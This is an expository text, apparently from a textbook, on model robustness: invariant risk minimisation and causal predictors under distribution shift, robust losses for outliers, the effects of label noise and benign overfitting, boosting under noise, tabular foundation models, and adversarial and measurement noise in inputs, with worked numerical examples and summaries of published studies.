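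**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment. The model has two parts. A representation φ turns the inputs into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective as

minimise over φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w is the best predictor on top of φ in every environment e

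In the example, the best coefficient for z differs between the two environments, so IRM drops z and keeps x. This makes predictions less accurate if the future resembles the past. In a new environment where s is 0.7, ignoring z adds 0.49b² to the squared error, while a coefficient of 0.8b adds only 0.01b². If s becomes −1, ignoring z adds b², while the coefficient of 0.8b adds 3.24b².

The exact constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network, so programs use a penalty instead. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) describes the usual version:

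minimise over f: Σ_e { R_e(f) + α × [slope of R_e(t × f) at t = 1]² }

Here t rescales the model's output. If the slope is zero in every environment, no small rescaling would reduce the loss in any of them. The weight α determines how much accuracy the analyst will give up to bring the slopes closer to zero. But a small penalty doesn't guarantee that the model has found stable features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model whose penalty is close to zero and which matches the ideal invariant model on nearly all the training data, yet behaves like an ordinary ERM model on inputs far from the training environments.

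**Anchor regression** is a compromise for linear models. *Anchor regression* (2018) uses an "anchor", an outside variable such as the year or the hospital that explains some of the differences within the training data. Let r be the model's error on a case, and let r_A be the part of that error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. The method minimises

E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between years or hospitals. If the relations are linear and nothing in the model influences the anchor, the solution gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts of the same kind as those in the training data, up to √γ times as large (three times for γ = 9). The method protects against shifts in the levels of the variables, including unmeasured ones, so it doesn't guard against every change in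 the coefficients.

**Using causal predictors only** is the most cautious approach. A causal model of diabetes could use smoking history, which affects the risk of the disease, but would leave out high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely. The approach relies on the idea that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes should stay the same when something changes the other variables. If the inputs may change by any amount but this relation holds, the causal model has the lowest worst-case error. The guarantee requires data on all the direct causes, and it does not establish which model does best under a mild shift.

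### Tests on images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the image benchmark DomainBed because earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight alternatives on seven datasets, each time training on all but one environment and testing on the remaining one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

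No alternative beat ERM by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three methods. "Ordinary selection" means choosing settings on held-out data from the training environments, and "test selection" means choosing them on data from the test environment, which a real user would not have.

| Method | All datasets, ordinary selection | Colored MNIST, ordinary selection | All datasets, test selection | Colored MNIST, test selection |
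|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 52.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| Robust optimisation | 65.5 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 61.2 |

Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets built to have concept shift. Its images are coloured handwritten digits, and the relation between colour and label differs between environments. With test selection, IRM beat ERM on it by 11.7 points. With ordinary selection the advantage disappeared, probably because settings that let a network use colour score best on data from the training environments. On the other six datasets, ERM beat IRM by an average of 1.8 points even with test selection.

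In those six datasets, the environments differ in the style or content of the images, but a dog has the same label in a photograph and a cartoon. DomainBed is therefore mostly a test of covariate shift, and its overall averages are little evidence of whether IRM can handle a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The Colored MNIST results suggest that it can, but only if the developer has data from the new environment to choose the settings. All the models were neural networks, so the benchmark doesn't compare them with classical models.

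*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that such methods disappoint partly because minimising a penalty together with the training loss can leave the training loss higher than necessary. This may reduce accuracy by more than the penalty improves it. The paper proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as they can.

### Tests of causal predictors

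Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal approach on 16 tabular tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes or hospital readmission for people in new regions or groups. For each task, they used published research to identify "causal" inputs, which almost certainly influence the outcome, and a wider set of "arguably causal" inputs. They then trained tree ensembles, neural networks and other models on each set and on all the inputs.

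Using all the inputs gave the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, allowing for sampling error. The shift gap, the other sense of robustness, was clearly smaller with all inputs than with only the causal ones in seven tasks. The causal inputs had a clear advantage only in predicting hospital deaths, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with inputs that are consequences of the outcome, adding even these to the causal inputs improved out-of-distribution accuracy.

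IRM and four related causal methods did not improve on standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them. Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually found none. One of them classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

Nastl and Hardt used judgement to sort the inputs, so they checked how much their choices mattered by drawing 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions came from a task predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy under the shift. That input is clearly a cause, so these exceptions don't support the causal approach.

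Machlanski and colleagues object that the test didn't meet the theory's conditions. They examined the three tasks with the largest differences in accuracy and found that many of the inputs labelled causal, such as birthplace and race in the income data, had the most unstable relations to the outcome, while many of the other inputs were stable. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were distorting the relations. On this view, the causal models did worse because they excluded stable inputs, much like dropping z in the example when s is close to 1.

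Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, but they question whether its assumptions hold in typical tabular data about people. The objection arguably strengthens their point, because if careful researchers with access to the literature can't identify the stable causes, a bank or hospital probably can't either.

### Hidden causes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute these results to hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. Let U be such a variable. Then in environment e,

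P_e(Y|X) = Σ_u P(Y|X, U = u) × P_e(U = u|X)

The first factor may be the same everywhere, but if the distribution of U differs between environments, the second factor changes, and so does the relation between X and Y. For instance, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. A model trained in one state can then be wrong in another even though all its inputs are causes of the outcome.

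This explains why non-causal inputs can help. An input that reflects U, even if it has no effect on the outcome, stands in for the missing cause and makes the remaining relation more stable. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed it falling. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment corrected the direction, and adding an input related to U reduced the error further. The education variable that improved Cai and colleagues' employment model in Maryland may have worked in a similar way.

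Reddy and colleagues also tested models on real datasets from the tabular benchmark TableShift. For boosted trees, average out-of-distribution accuracy was 69.9% with the causal inputs, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. For an ordinary neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%, so adding the remaining inputs to the arguably causal ones didn't help. A network trained with IRM on all the inputs reached only 64.9%. Its accuracy fell less under shift than the ordinary network's, by 6.3 points against 10.3, but only because it was much less accurate before the shift. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, which may put IRM at a particular disadvantage.

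The evidence that hidden confounders caused the shifts in these datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the inputs are known, and got values of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets. For a yes-or-no outcome this quantity can't exceed 1 bit, so the estimates must be too high. The shifts could also have other causes. For example, states may have different rules on who qualifies for food stamps, which changes the relation between inputs and outcome directly.

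Causal selection is most likely to help when someone has a specific reason to expect a relation to stop holding. One promising case that Nastl and Hardt mention is predicting deaths in a hospital that has replaced its information system. In their simulations, as in the example with z, causal inputs do best only when the shift is strong. The call centre's managers knew they were about to reorganise the queues, so they had reason to distrust queue type as an input before any new data arrived.

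## Outliers and wrong labels in the training data

When training data contain outliers and wrong labels, some of the records are false, though new cases may still resemble the old ones. In the shifts described so far, the training records were correct and the world changed afterwards.

### Contamination, influence and breakdown

Huber's contamination model, mentioned earlier, dates from 1964. If F is the distribution that an analyst wants to study, the data actually come from

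(1 − ε)F + εG

Here ε is a small fraction and G can be any distribution. The analyst doesn't know G or which records came from it.

The influence function measures how an estimate T reacts to a tiny amount of contamination at a single value x:

IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε as ε approaches 0

where δₓ is a distribution that always produces the value x. For the mean, the influence function is x minus the mean, so it grows without limit as x moves away. For the median, every value above the median has the same influence, however extreme it is.

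The breakdown point is the share of the data that must be contaminated before bad values can move an estimate any distance. In large samples it is 50% for the median and 0% for the mean, which a single extreme value can move any distance. No useful estimate can have a breakdown point above 50%, because once most of the data are bad, nothing in them shows which part is good.

Take ten values of 10 and one of 1,000. Their mean is 100 and their median is 10.

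The median resists outliers, but if errors follow a normal distribution, it needs about 57% more data than the mean to be equally precise. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are genuine but fairly common, the mean can be less precise than the median. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the mean needs about 62% more data. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, is a compromise between the two. The astronomer Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light include two obvious outliers. Removing them raises the mean from 26.2 to 27.75 (in the dataset's coded units), but the 10% trimmed mean only from 27.43 to 27.67.

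### Least squares and its repairs

Ordinary least squares also has a breakdown point of zero, so classical models are not necessarily robust. Suppose eleven cases with inputs 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 lie exactly on the line y = x. Recording the last outcome as 1,000 instead of 10 raises the fitted slope from 1 to 46. An error of the same size at x = 5 leaves the slope at 1 but raises every prediction by 90.

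Huber's repair was to change the loss. For a residual r, the difference between the outcome and the prediction, the Huber loss is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise

Small errors count the same as they do in least squares, but no case's pull on the line can exceed k. In the example where the last outcome is wrong, setting k = 1 gives a slope of 1.07 instead of 46.

Redescending losses go further and let the pull fall back to zero for very large errors. For Tukey's biweight, the pull is

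r(1 − r²/c²)² if |r| < c, and 0 otherwise

The wrong outcome then has no effect, and the slope is exactly 1. But such a loss can have several local minima, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

Neither loss reliably handles a case with high leverage, meaning one whose inputs are far from those of all the other cases. Suppose the clerk gets the last outcome right but records its input as 1,000 instead of 10. Least squares then gives an almost flat line, with a slope of 0.006, that passes within 0.1 of the bad case and misses some of the good ones by 4.5, so the bad case doesn't look like an outlier. Huber loss (k = 1) doesn't help, because its total is about 20 for the flat line and 989.5 for the true line. The biweight loss (c = 4.685) is lower for the true line, 3.7 compared with about 21, but a search that starts from the flat line stays near the flat line.

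Some estimators resist leverage. Least trimmed squares, for example, fits a line to whichever subset of a set size, such as just over half the cases, gives the best fit, and ignores the rest. It recovers y = x here and has a breakdown point close to 50%. Computing it exactly is slow when there are many inputs, and it wastes information when the data are clean.

Tree ensembles resist outliers in the inputs but can be vulnerable to outliers in the outcomes. A tree uses only the order of the input values, so an input of 1,000 affects it no more than an input of 10 would. With squared-error loss, however, a tree predicts the mean outcome of each group of cases. If the outcomes in a group are 8, 9 and 1,000, the tree predicts 339 for all three cases.

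### Robust losses in neural networks

Huber loss is as easy to use in a neural network as in a regression, and it gives some of the same protection from heavy-tailed errors. It also changes what the network predicts. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the mean outcome for given inputs, one trained on absolute error the median, and one trained on Huber loss something in between. If most of an insurer's customers make no claim in a year, a network trained on absolute error may predict zero for almost everyone, which is useless for setting premiums.

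A robust loss also helps less when a network is flexible enough to fit every training outcome exactly. All the residuals are then zero, and squared error and Huber loss have the same minimum. Such a network could pass through the first ten cases in the example and rise steeply towards the false value of 1,000. Its predictions near x = 10 would be badly wrong, but those below 9 might be nearly right. With a straight line fitted by least squares, the false value causes errors across the whole range.

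Outliers can also disturb training. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights according to the mean of many examples' gradients, and one bad example can move a mean any distance. Taking the median gradient for each weight is only a partial solution in high dimensions. If 5% of the data are bad, they can shift the median of one normally distributed quantity by about 0.07 standard deviations. Over 10,000 quantities, these shifts add up to a distance of 6.6 standard deviations. Since 2016 computer scientists have had practical algorithms whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. These algorithms find directions in which the data vary more than expected and remove the most extreme examples in those directions. They rely on assumptions about how much good data vary. Capping the length of each example's gradient takes less computation and works much like Huber's limit on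 the influence of each case.

### What flipped labels do to probabilities

Suppose a fraction d of the labels in a two-class training set are flipped at random. For a case whose true probability of the event is p, the apparent probability is

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p)

If each label is flipped with probability d = 0.1, a true risk of 15% becomes 22%. A bank that rejects applicants above a 20% risk would now reject an applicant with this risk, but a bank with a 50% threshold would still accept them. As long as d is below one half, random flips move every probability towards 50% without crossing it and leave the ranking of cases unchanged. A model trained on noisy labels can therefore have almost the same AUC and accuracy as one trained on clean labels, yet be badly calibrated.

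The effect on rare events is especially large. If 2% of patients have a disease and 10% of labels are wrong, 11.6% of patients are labeled as having it, and only about one in six of those does. An analyst who knows the error rate d can recover the true probability by subtracting d from the apparent one and dividing the result by 1 − 2d.

Real errors seldom affect both classes equally. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, give a more general formula, in which the chance of a flip can depend on both the true class and the inputs:

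apparent P(y|x) = [1 − ρ_y(x)] × P(y|x) + ρ_other(x) × P(other|x)

ρ_y(x) is the chance that a case of class y with inputs x has the wrong label. If doctors miss 30% of cases of a disease and never diagnose it falsely, a patient with a 60% chance of having the disease has only a 42% chance of being labelled as having it, so a threshold of 50% gives the wrong answer. If doctors miss the disease more often in young patients, the ranking of patients by risk can change too. A flexible model will then learn the doctors' pattern of errors as if it were a fact about the disease, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

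Even random label flips can make a classical model misspecified. Logistic regression allows probabilities to approach 0 and 1, but with 10% of labels flipped, the probability of a positive noisy label lies between 10% and 90%. No choice of coefficients fits that curve exactly. A simple solution is to model the flips by fitting d + (1 − 2d) × logistic(b₀ + b₁x₁ + …) to the noisy labels, where d is the probability of a flip. This model is correctly specified again, provided that the flips are random.

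Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, simulated this problem with linear discriminant analysis. In one simulation, 90% of the cases belonged to class 1, and the inputs followed normal distributions that met the method's assumptions exactly. With 30% of the labels flipped, 79% of the cases labelled 0 really belong to class 1. Even with unlimited data, the method misplaces the boundary and misses 42% of the true class 0 cases, compared with 22% when the labels are clean.

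### Memorising labels and learning from noisy ones

Networks can also fit labels that contain no information. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones and trained several standard networks on them. A version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images it scored 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also fitted them perfectly, but scored 86% on test images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

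A model can memorise labels when it has enough parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labels for n cases with d inputs. A logistic regression with ten inputs cannot memorise thousands of labels, but a linear model can if it has at least as many independent inputs as cases.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed number of correctly labelled images of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. With 100 added, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, since a random label is right a tenth of the time. Even so, a convolutional network trained on these data was 91% accurate on clean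 test images.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because in the first experiment more noise meant fewer correct labels, while Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels constant. They found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. In a large dataset, random errors are spread across the classes and largely cancel out, leaving a small surplus of correct labels. Reaching 90% accuracy still took a lot of data. With 10 noisy labels for each clean one, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels, or 22,000 images in all. With 50, it needed about 10,000 clean labels, or 510,000 images.

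The experiment also included a perceptron, which has no hidden layers and is therefore a linear classifier. Its accuracy fell to about 40% at the highest noise level. Larger networks generally did better, so flexibility seems to have helped more than it hurt, at least for digits. But Rolnick and colleagues did not test a carefully regularised logistic regression, so the low accuracy may be due as much to this particular perceptron as to the limits of linear models.

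The network could succeed because the true class was still the most common label for an image. By the formula for flipped labels, this holds with ten classes and symmetric errors until 90% of labels are wrong, and the noisiest digit data were at 89%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that some networks reach the best possible accuracy if the dataset is large enough and the share of wrong labels is below this limit, which is (K − 1)/K for K classes. The proof covers networks whose estimated probabilities converge to the right values as data increase. The same reasoning would apply to any other method with this property, so it doesn't show that networks have a special advantage.

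Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong classes. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. All these errors depended only on the true class, whereas human labellers' mistakes often depend on the image too, as with the ImageNet labels described earlier.

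### When fitting noise is harmless

A model that fits every wrong label can still predict well if each wrong label affects very few new cases. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for a linear model with more parameters than training cases. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data perfectly, and they studied the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

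Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. The extra squared error caused by noise of variance σ² is, up to a constant factor,

σ² × (k/n + n/R), with R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where n is the number of training cases, k is the number of important directions, and the sums run over the remaining directions. R has the same form as the effective sample size used earlier for weighted data. It counts the unimportant directions, giving less credit if a few of them dominate.

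Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, 10 important directions and 100,000 unimportant ones with equal variance. The bracket is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000, or 0.02, so fitting the noise perfectly does little harm. The noise goes into coefficients that hardly affect new predictions. With 5,000 unimportant directions, the second term alone would be 0.2. The unimportant directions must also have little variance in total, or the model will lose part of the true relation among them. A regression on a table with 20 columns and thousands of rows has far too few directions for this, and ordinary least squares averages the noise out instead of fitting it.

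The theorem is about linear models that minimise the ordinary sum of squares. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) examines other ways to choose among perfect fits, and finds that results for normally distributed data can differ greatly from those for other data.

Real networks usually do worse than this ideal. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their error as the training set grows without limit while the share of noise stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible, catastrophic if a classifier ends up no better than guessing, and tempered if the error settles somewhere between. They trained a network to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipped some of the training labels and let the network fit every label, including the flipped ones. More flips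 led to more errors on clean test images, and the harm remained as the training set grew, so the overfitting was tempered.

A rule that copies the label of the most similar training case behaves the same way. If the classes are clearly separate and a tenth of the labels are wrong, about a tenth of its predictions will be wrong, however large the training set is. These errors disappear if the rule instead takes a vote among several similar cases and uses more of them as the dataset grows.

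The usual remedy for networks is to stop training early. Mallinar and colleagues found that networks were benign when training stopped before they had fitted all the noise. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the same network was benign after one pass through the data and tempered after it had fitted every label. How much wrong labels harm a network depends heavily on how long the developer trains it.

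By the same definitions, a misspecified logistic regression is tempered too. It can't memorise wrong labels, but its error settles above the lowest possible error because it can't represent the true relationship between inputs and labels.

### Boosting under label noise

Boosting concentrates on the errors left by earlier rounds, so later rounds may keep adjusting the model to fit a mislabeled case. How strongly they do so depends on the loss. Let m be the margin, which is positive if the prediction agrees with the label, negative if it disagrees, and further from zero if the prediction is more confident. AdaBoost, an early boosting method, uses the loss e⁻ᵐ, while LogitBoost uses log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the loss of logistic regression. At m = −5, AdaBoost's loss is about 148 and LogitBoost's is about 5.

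A gentler loss does not remove the problem in principle. Long and Servedio (2009) proved this in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* for a broad class of convex losses that includes both of these losses. For any loss in the class and any rate of random label flips below one half, they constructed a tiny dataset that is easy to classify without noise, but on which the method gets half the cases wrong with noise. Stopping early or limiting the size of the weights doesn't prevent such failures.

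Their dataset has two inputs and four cases, all with the true label "positive". The score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no intercept. The table shows the logistic loss applied to a version of the dataset with 10% of the labels flipped.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Number of cases | True label | Fitted probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | positive | 91% |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | positive | 72% |
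| (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | positive | 46% |

Using x₁ alone would classify every case correctly. But a large weight on x₁ produces a large loss on the flipped copies of the first case, and a small weight gives the other cases scores near zero. A large positive weight on x₂ can then reduce the total loss further, because it lowers the loss on the second case, even though it misclassifies the last two. Adding an intercept would fix this example, but not if the dataset also contained a mirror image of each case with the opposite label.

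Logistic regression on these two inputs minimises the same loss, so it fails too. The failure is another case of misspecification, because after the flips the right probability is 90% for every case, and no weighted sum of these inputs produces that. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, show that neither the convex loss nor boosting itself causes the failure. When they boosted decision trees on the same data, the method found the best predictions at any noise level, because trees can treat each case separately. Their analysis assumes that the training data contain every possible input, so it doesn't show how well boosted trees predict new cases.

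Label noise makes boosting less accurate on real data but does not make it fail completely. Mazuelas and Álvarez tested several boosting methods on eight common datasets, including ones on credit and diabetes. The table gives average error rates in per cent, calculated from their rounded results for each dataset.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% of labels flipped | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3 | 22.3 | 3.9 |
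| LogitBoost | 18.7 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| XGBoost with squared loss | 21.4 | 23.3 | 1.8 |
| RMBoost | 17.9 | 19.7 | 1.8 |

LogitBoost lost less accuracy than AdaBoost, as its gentler loss function would suggest. XGBoost with squared loss was among the methods that lost the least accuracy, but it had the highest error both before and after the flips. In theory, random flips should not affect squared loss if there is enough data. RMBoost limits how large any case's margin can become. Some caution about its lead is appropriate because it is Mazuelas and Álvarez's own method. Results also varied between runs, typically by 2 to 5 percentage points on a single dataset.

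### Recent tests with tabular foundation models

The newest comparisons concern tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. In simulations by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, TabPFN did much better than linear discriminant analysis when labels were wrong. With 30% of labels flipped and at least 5,000 training cases, it came close to the best possible accuracy. With 40% flipped, it did clearly worse on small training sets. It also matched or beat linear discriminant analysis on clean labels, so its robustness did not make it less accurate there.

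TabPFN's pretraining probably explains much of this. Its developers trained it on about 130 million artificial datasets that contained random noise, so its training involved separating patterns from errors. This helps only if the new data resemble some of the artificial datasets. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues gave TabPFN data in which 100 inputs all had the same linear effect on a numerical outcome, it predicted substantially worse than ordinary least squares, and more data did not help.

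*TabICLv2* (2026), the paper on the neural network of that name, compares it and a version of its rival TabPFN with tree ensembles. The test used six real two-class datasets with little noise of their own and replaced up to half of the training labels with random ones, which makes up to about a quarter of all training labels wrong if both labels are equally likely. The two networks tended to lose less AUC than the tree ensembles. At least one of the ensembles, CatBoost, used default settings, and stronger regularisation chosen for noisy data might have narrowed the difference. TabPFN also scored higher than XGBoost on deliberately poisoned tables in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

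*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's AUC did not fall when up to 35% of labels were flipped at random. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because random flips at that rate leave the true ranking of cases intact, so any model that averages over enough data could do well on AUC. The predicted probabilities are a harder test. With 35% of labels flipped, a model that fitted the noisy labels perfectly would predict a risk of 36.5% for a case whose true risk is 5%.

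Zhang, Tan and colleagues included a classical model but no tree ensembles, while the *TabICLv2* test focused on tree ensembles. A more informative experiment would test logistic regression, tuned tree ensembles and a foundation model on the same tables. It would also use errors that depend on the inputs, as mistakes in medical records or credit files often do, and measure calibration as well as AUC.

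## Noise in the inputs at prediction time

Even a well-fitted model can predict badly if its inputs are noisy. The error this noise adds depends mainly on how steeply the prediction changes with each input.

### Random and worst-case noise in a linear model

A linear model computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, which logistic regression then converts into a probability. If every input has independent noise with standard deviation s, the score changes by a random amount with standard deviation

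s × ‖w‖₂ = s × √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

An adversary who can change each input by up to e does better by raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. The largest possible change is

e × ‖w‖₁ = e × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01, and s and e are both 0.1. Random noise typically changes the score by 0.1, because most of the errors cancel out, while the worst-case change is 10. If a logistic regression gives a case a score of 2, which is a probability of 88%, random noise typically leaves the probability between 87% and 89%, but an adversary can push it down to 0.03%.

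The ratio between the two changes is at most √d when s and e are equal. It is 100 here, but would be at most about 3 in a credit model with ten inputs.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this on handwritten digits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. An attack that changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised it to 99%. On all ten digits, the same kind of attack produced error rates of 99.9% for a softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes) and 89.4% for a neural network. However, the network was more confident in its answers, with an average confidence of 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax regression.

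Training on attacked images cut the network's error rate under attack to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model can improve less this way, because its output can't stay constant around each training case and still differ between cases.

They also argue that networks are vulnerable because networks behave almost linearly, but this claim is more doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks use. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers do not always suffer from such attacks. The calculation above shows that a linear model with many inputs can be vulnerable, but it doesn't establish why networks are vulnerable.

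### From random noise to adversarial noise

The factor of √d also appears in networks. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that alters a classifier's answer to have the same effect. The proof covers linear classifiers and others whose boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat. For one ImageNet network, √d is about 400, so an image can be very close to a wrong answer and still withstand a lot of random noise.

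Even slightly adversarial noise is much more dangerous than random noise. If an attacker can choose the worst change within m random directions, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1% of d. In tests on four image networks, the average distances were within 10% of this prediction.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the relation around to predict adversarial errors from random ones. Suppose a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong when the noise has standard deviation σ. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

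σ × z(μ)

where z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 away. An occasional mistake under heavy random noise therefore implies a mistake more than 20 times closer to the image.

Ford and colleagues found that, for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance from most images to the nearest error was close to this prediction. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' error rates in ordinary noise would suggest. By a theorem about Gaussian noise, if any classifier's error rate μ under the noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within σ × z(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so a linear model is as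 resistant to attack, in this sense, as its error rate in noise allows, though a high error rate still leaves many noisy images close to an error.

### Training with noise

Analysts can prepare a model for noisy inputs by adding noise to the training inputs. For linear regression, this is the same as ridge regression. Let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance s² in each input, independent across inputs and of the data. The expected squared error on a training case is

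E[(y − w·(x + ξ))²] = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x) E[w·ξ] + E[(w·ξ)²]

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero, and the last is s²‖w‖². Summing over n training cases gives

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + n s² ‖w‖²

which is the objective of ridge regression with a penalty of ns². Noise at prediction time adds the same s²‖w‖² to the expected error. An analyst with clean training data who knows how noisy future inputs will be can therefore choose the penalty directly. The penalty helps by spreading weight over inputs that carry the same information. If two inputs are nearly identical, giving each a weight of ½ instead of giving one a weight of 1 halves the variance due to noise.

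Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. For a network f and small noise, a Taylor expansion gives an expected squared error of about

(f(x) − y)² + s² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + s² (f(x) − y) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

A flexible network trained on plenty of data predicts close to the average outcome for each x, so f(x) − y averages nearly zero and the last term becomes negligible. That leaves a penalty on steep responses to the inputs. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so this is the ridge regression penalty.

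Bishop notes that the analysis is not specific to neural networks. For logistic regression with log loss, the penalty for each case is approximately ½ s² p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the predicted probability. The penalty is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for confident predictions.

Training with random noise gives little protection against large attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, and their error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training. The formula from Ford and colleagues suggests this is because large attacks move an image much farther than the distance to the nearest error. A linear classifier that errs on 1% of images with noise of 0.25 has its nearest error about 0.6 away, but an attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.25 covers a distance of 7.

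Noise does help against smaller attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that noise removed most adversarial errors on an artificial visual task. The remaining errors tended to be hard cases near the true boundary between classes.

### Measurement error

Often the training inputs are noisy already. In a linear regression with one input, random measurement error shrinks the estimated slope by what *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* calls the attenuation factor:

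variance of the true input / (variance of the true input + variance of the error)

Suppose true blood pressure has a standard deviation of 16 points between patients, and the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 8. The error multiplies the regression slope by 256 / (256 + 64) = 0.8. If an outcome truly rises by 0.5 units per point of blood pressure, a regression on single readings gives a slope of 0.4.

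For logistic regression the factor is only approximate, and it is most accurate when the effect or the error is small. When inputs are correlated, error in one also distorts the coefficients of the others, because a well-measured input can pick up part of the effect of a badly measured one.

A statistician who knows the size of the error can divide the fitted slope by 0.8 to recover the true slope. This correction is right for estimating the effect of true blood pressure, but it makes predictions worse if doctors will keep using single readings. The table shows the expected squared error of each slope, excluding the outcome's own random variation.

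| Slope | Future patients have single readings | Future patients have exact readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (uncorrected) | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 (corrected) | 16.0 | 0 |

The shallower slope predicts better from single readings because part of any unusually high reading is probably error. Ridge regression on exact readings, with the penalty derived above, would also give a slope of 0.4. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* points out another drawback of the correction, which removes the bias but makes the estimate more variable. Here, dividing by 0.8 increases the standard error of the slope by a quarter.

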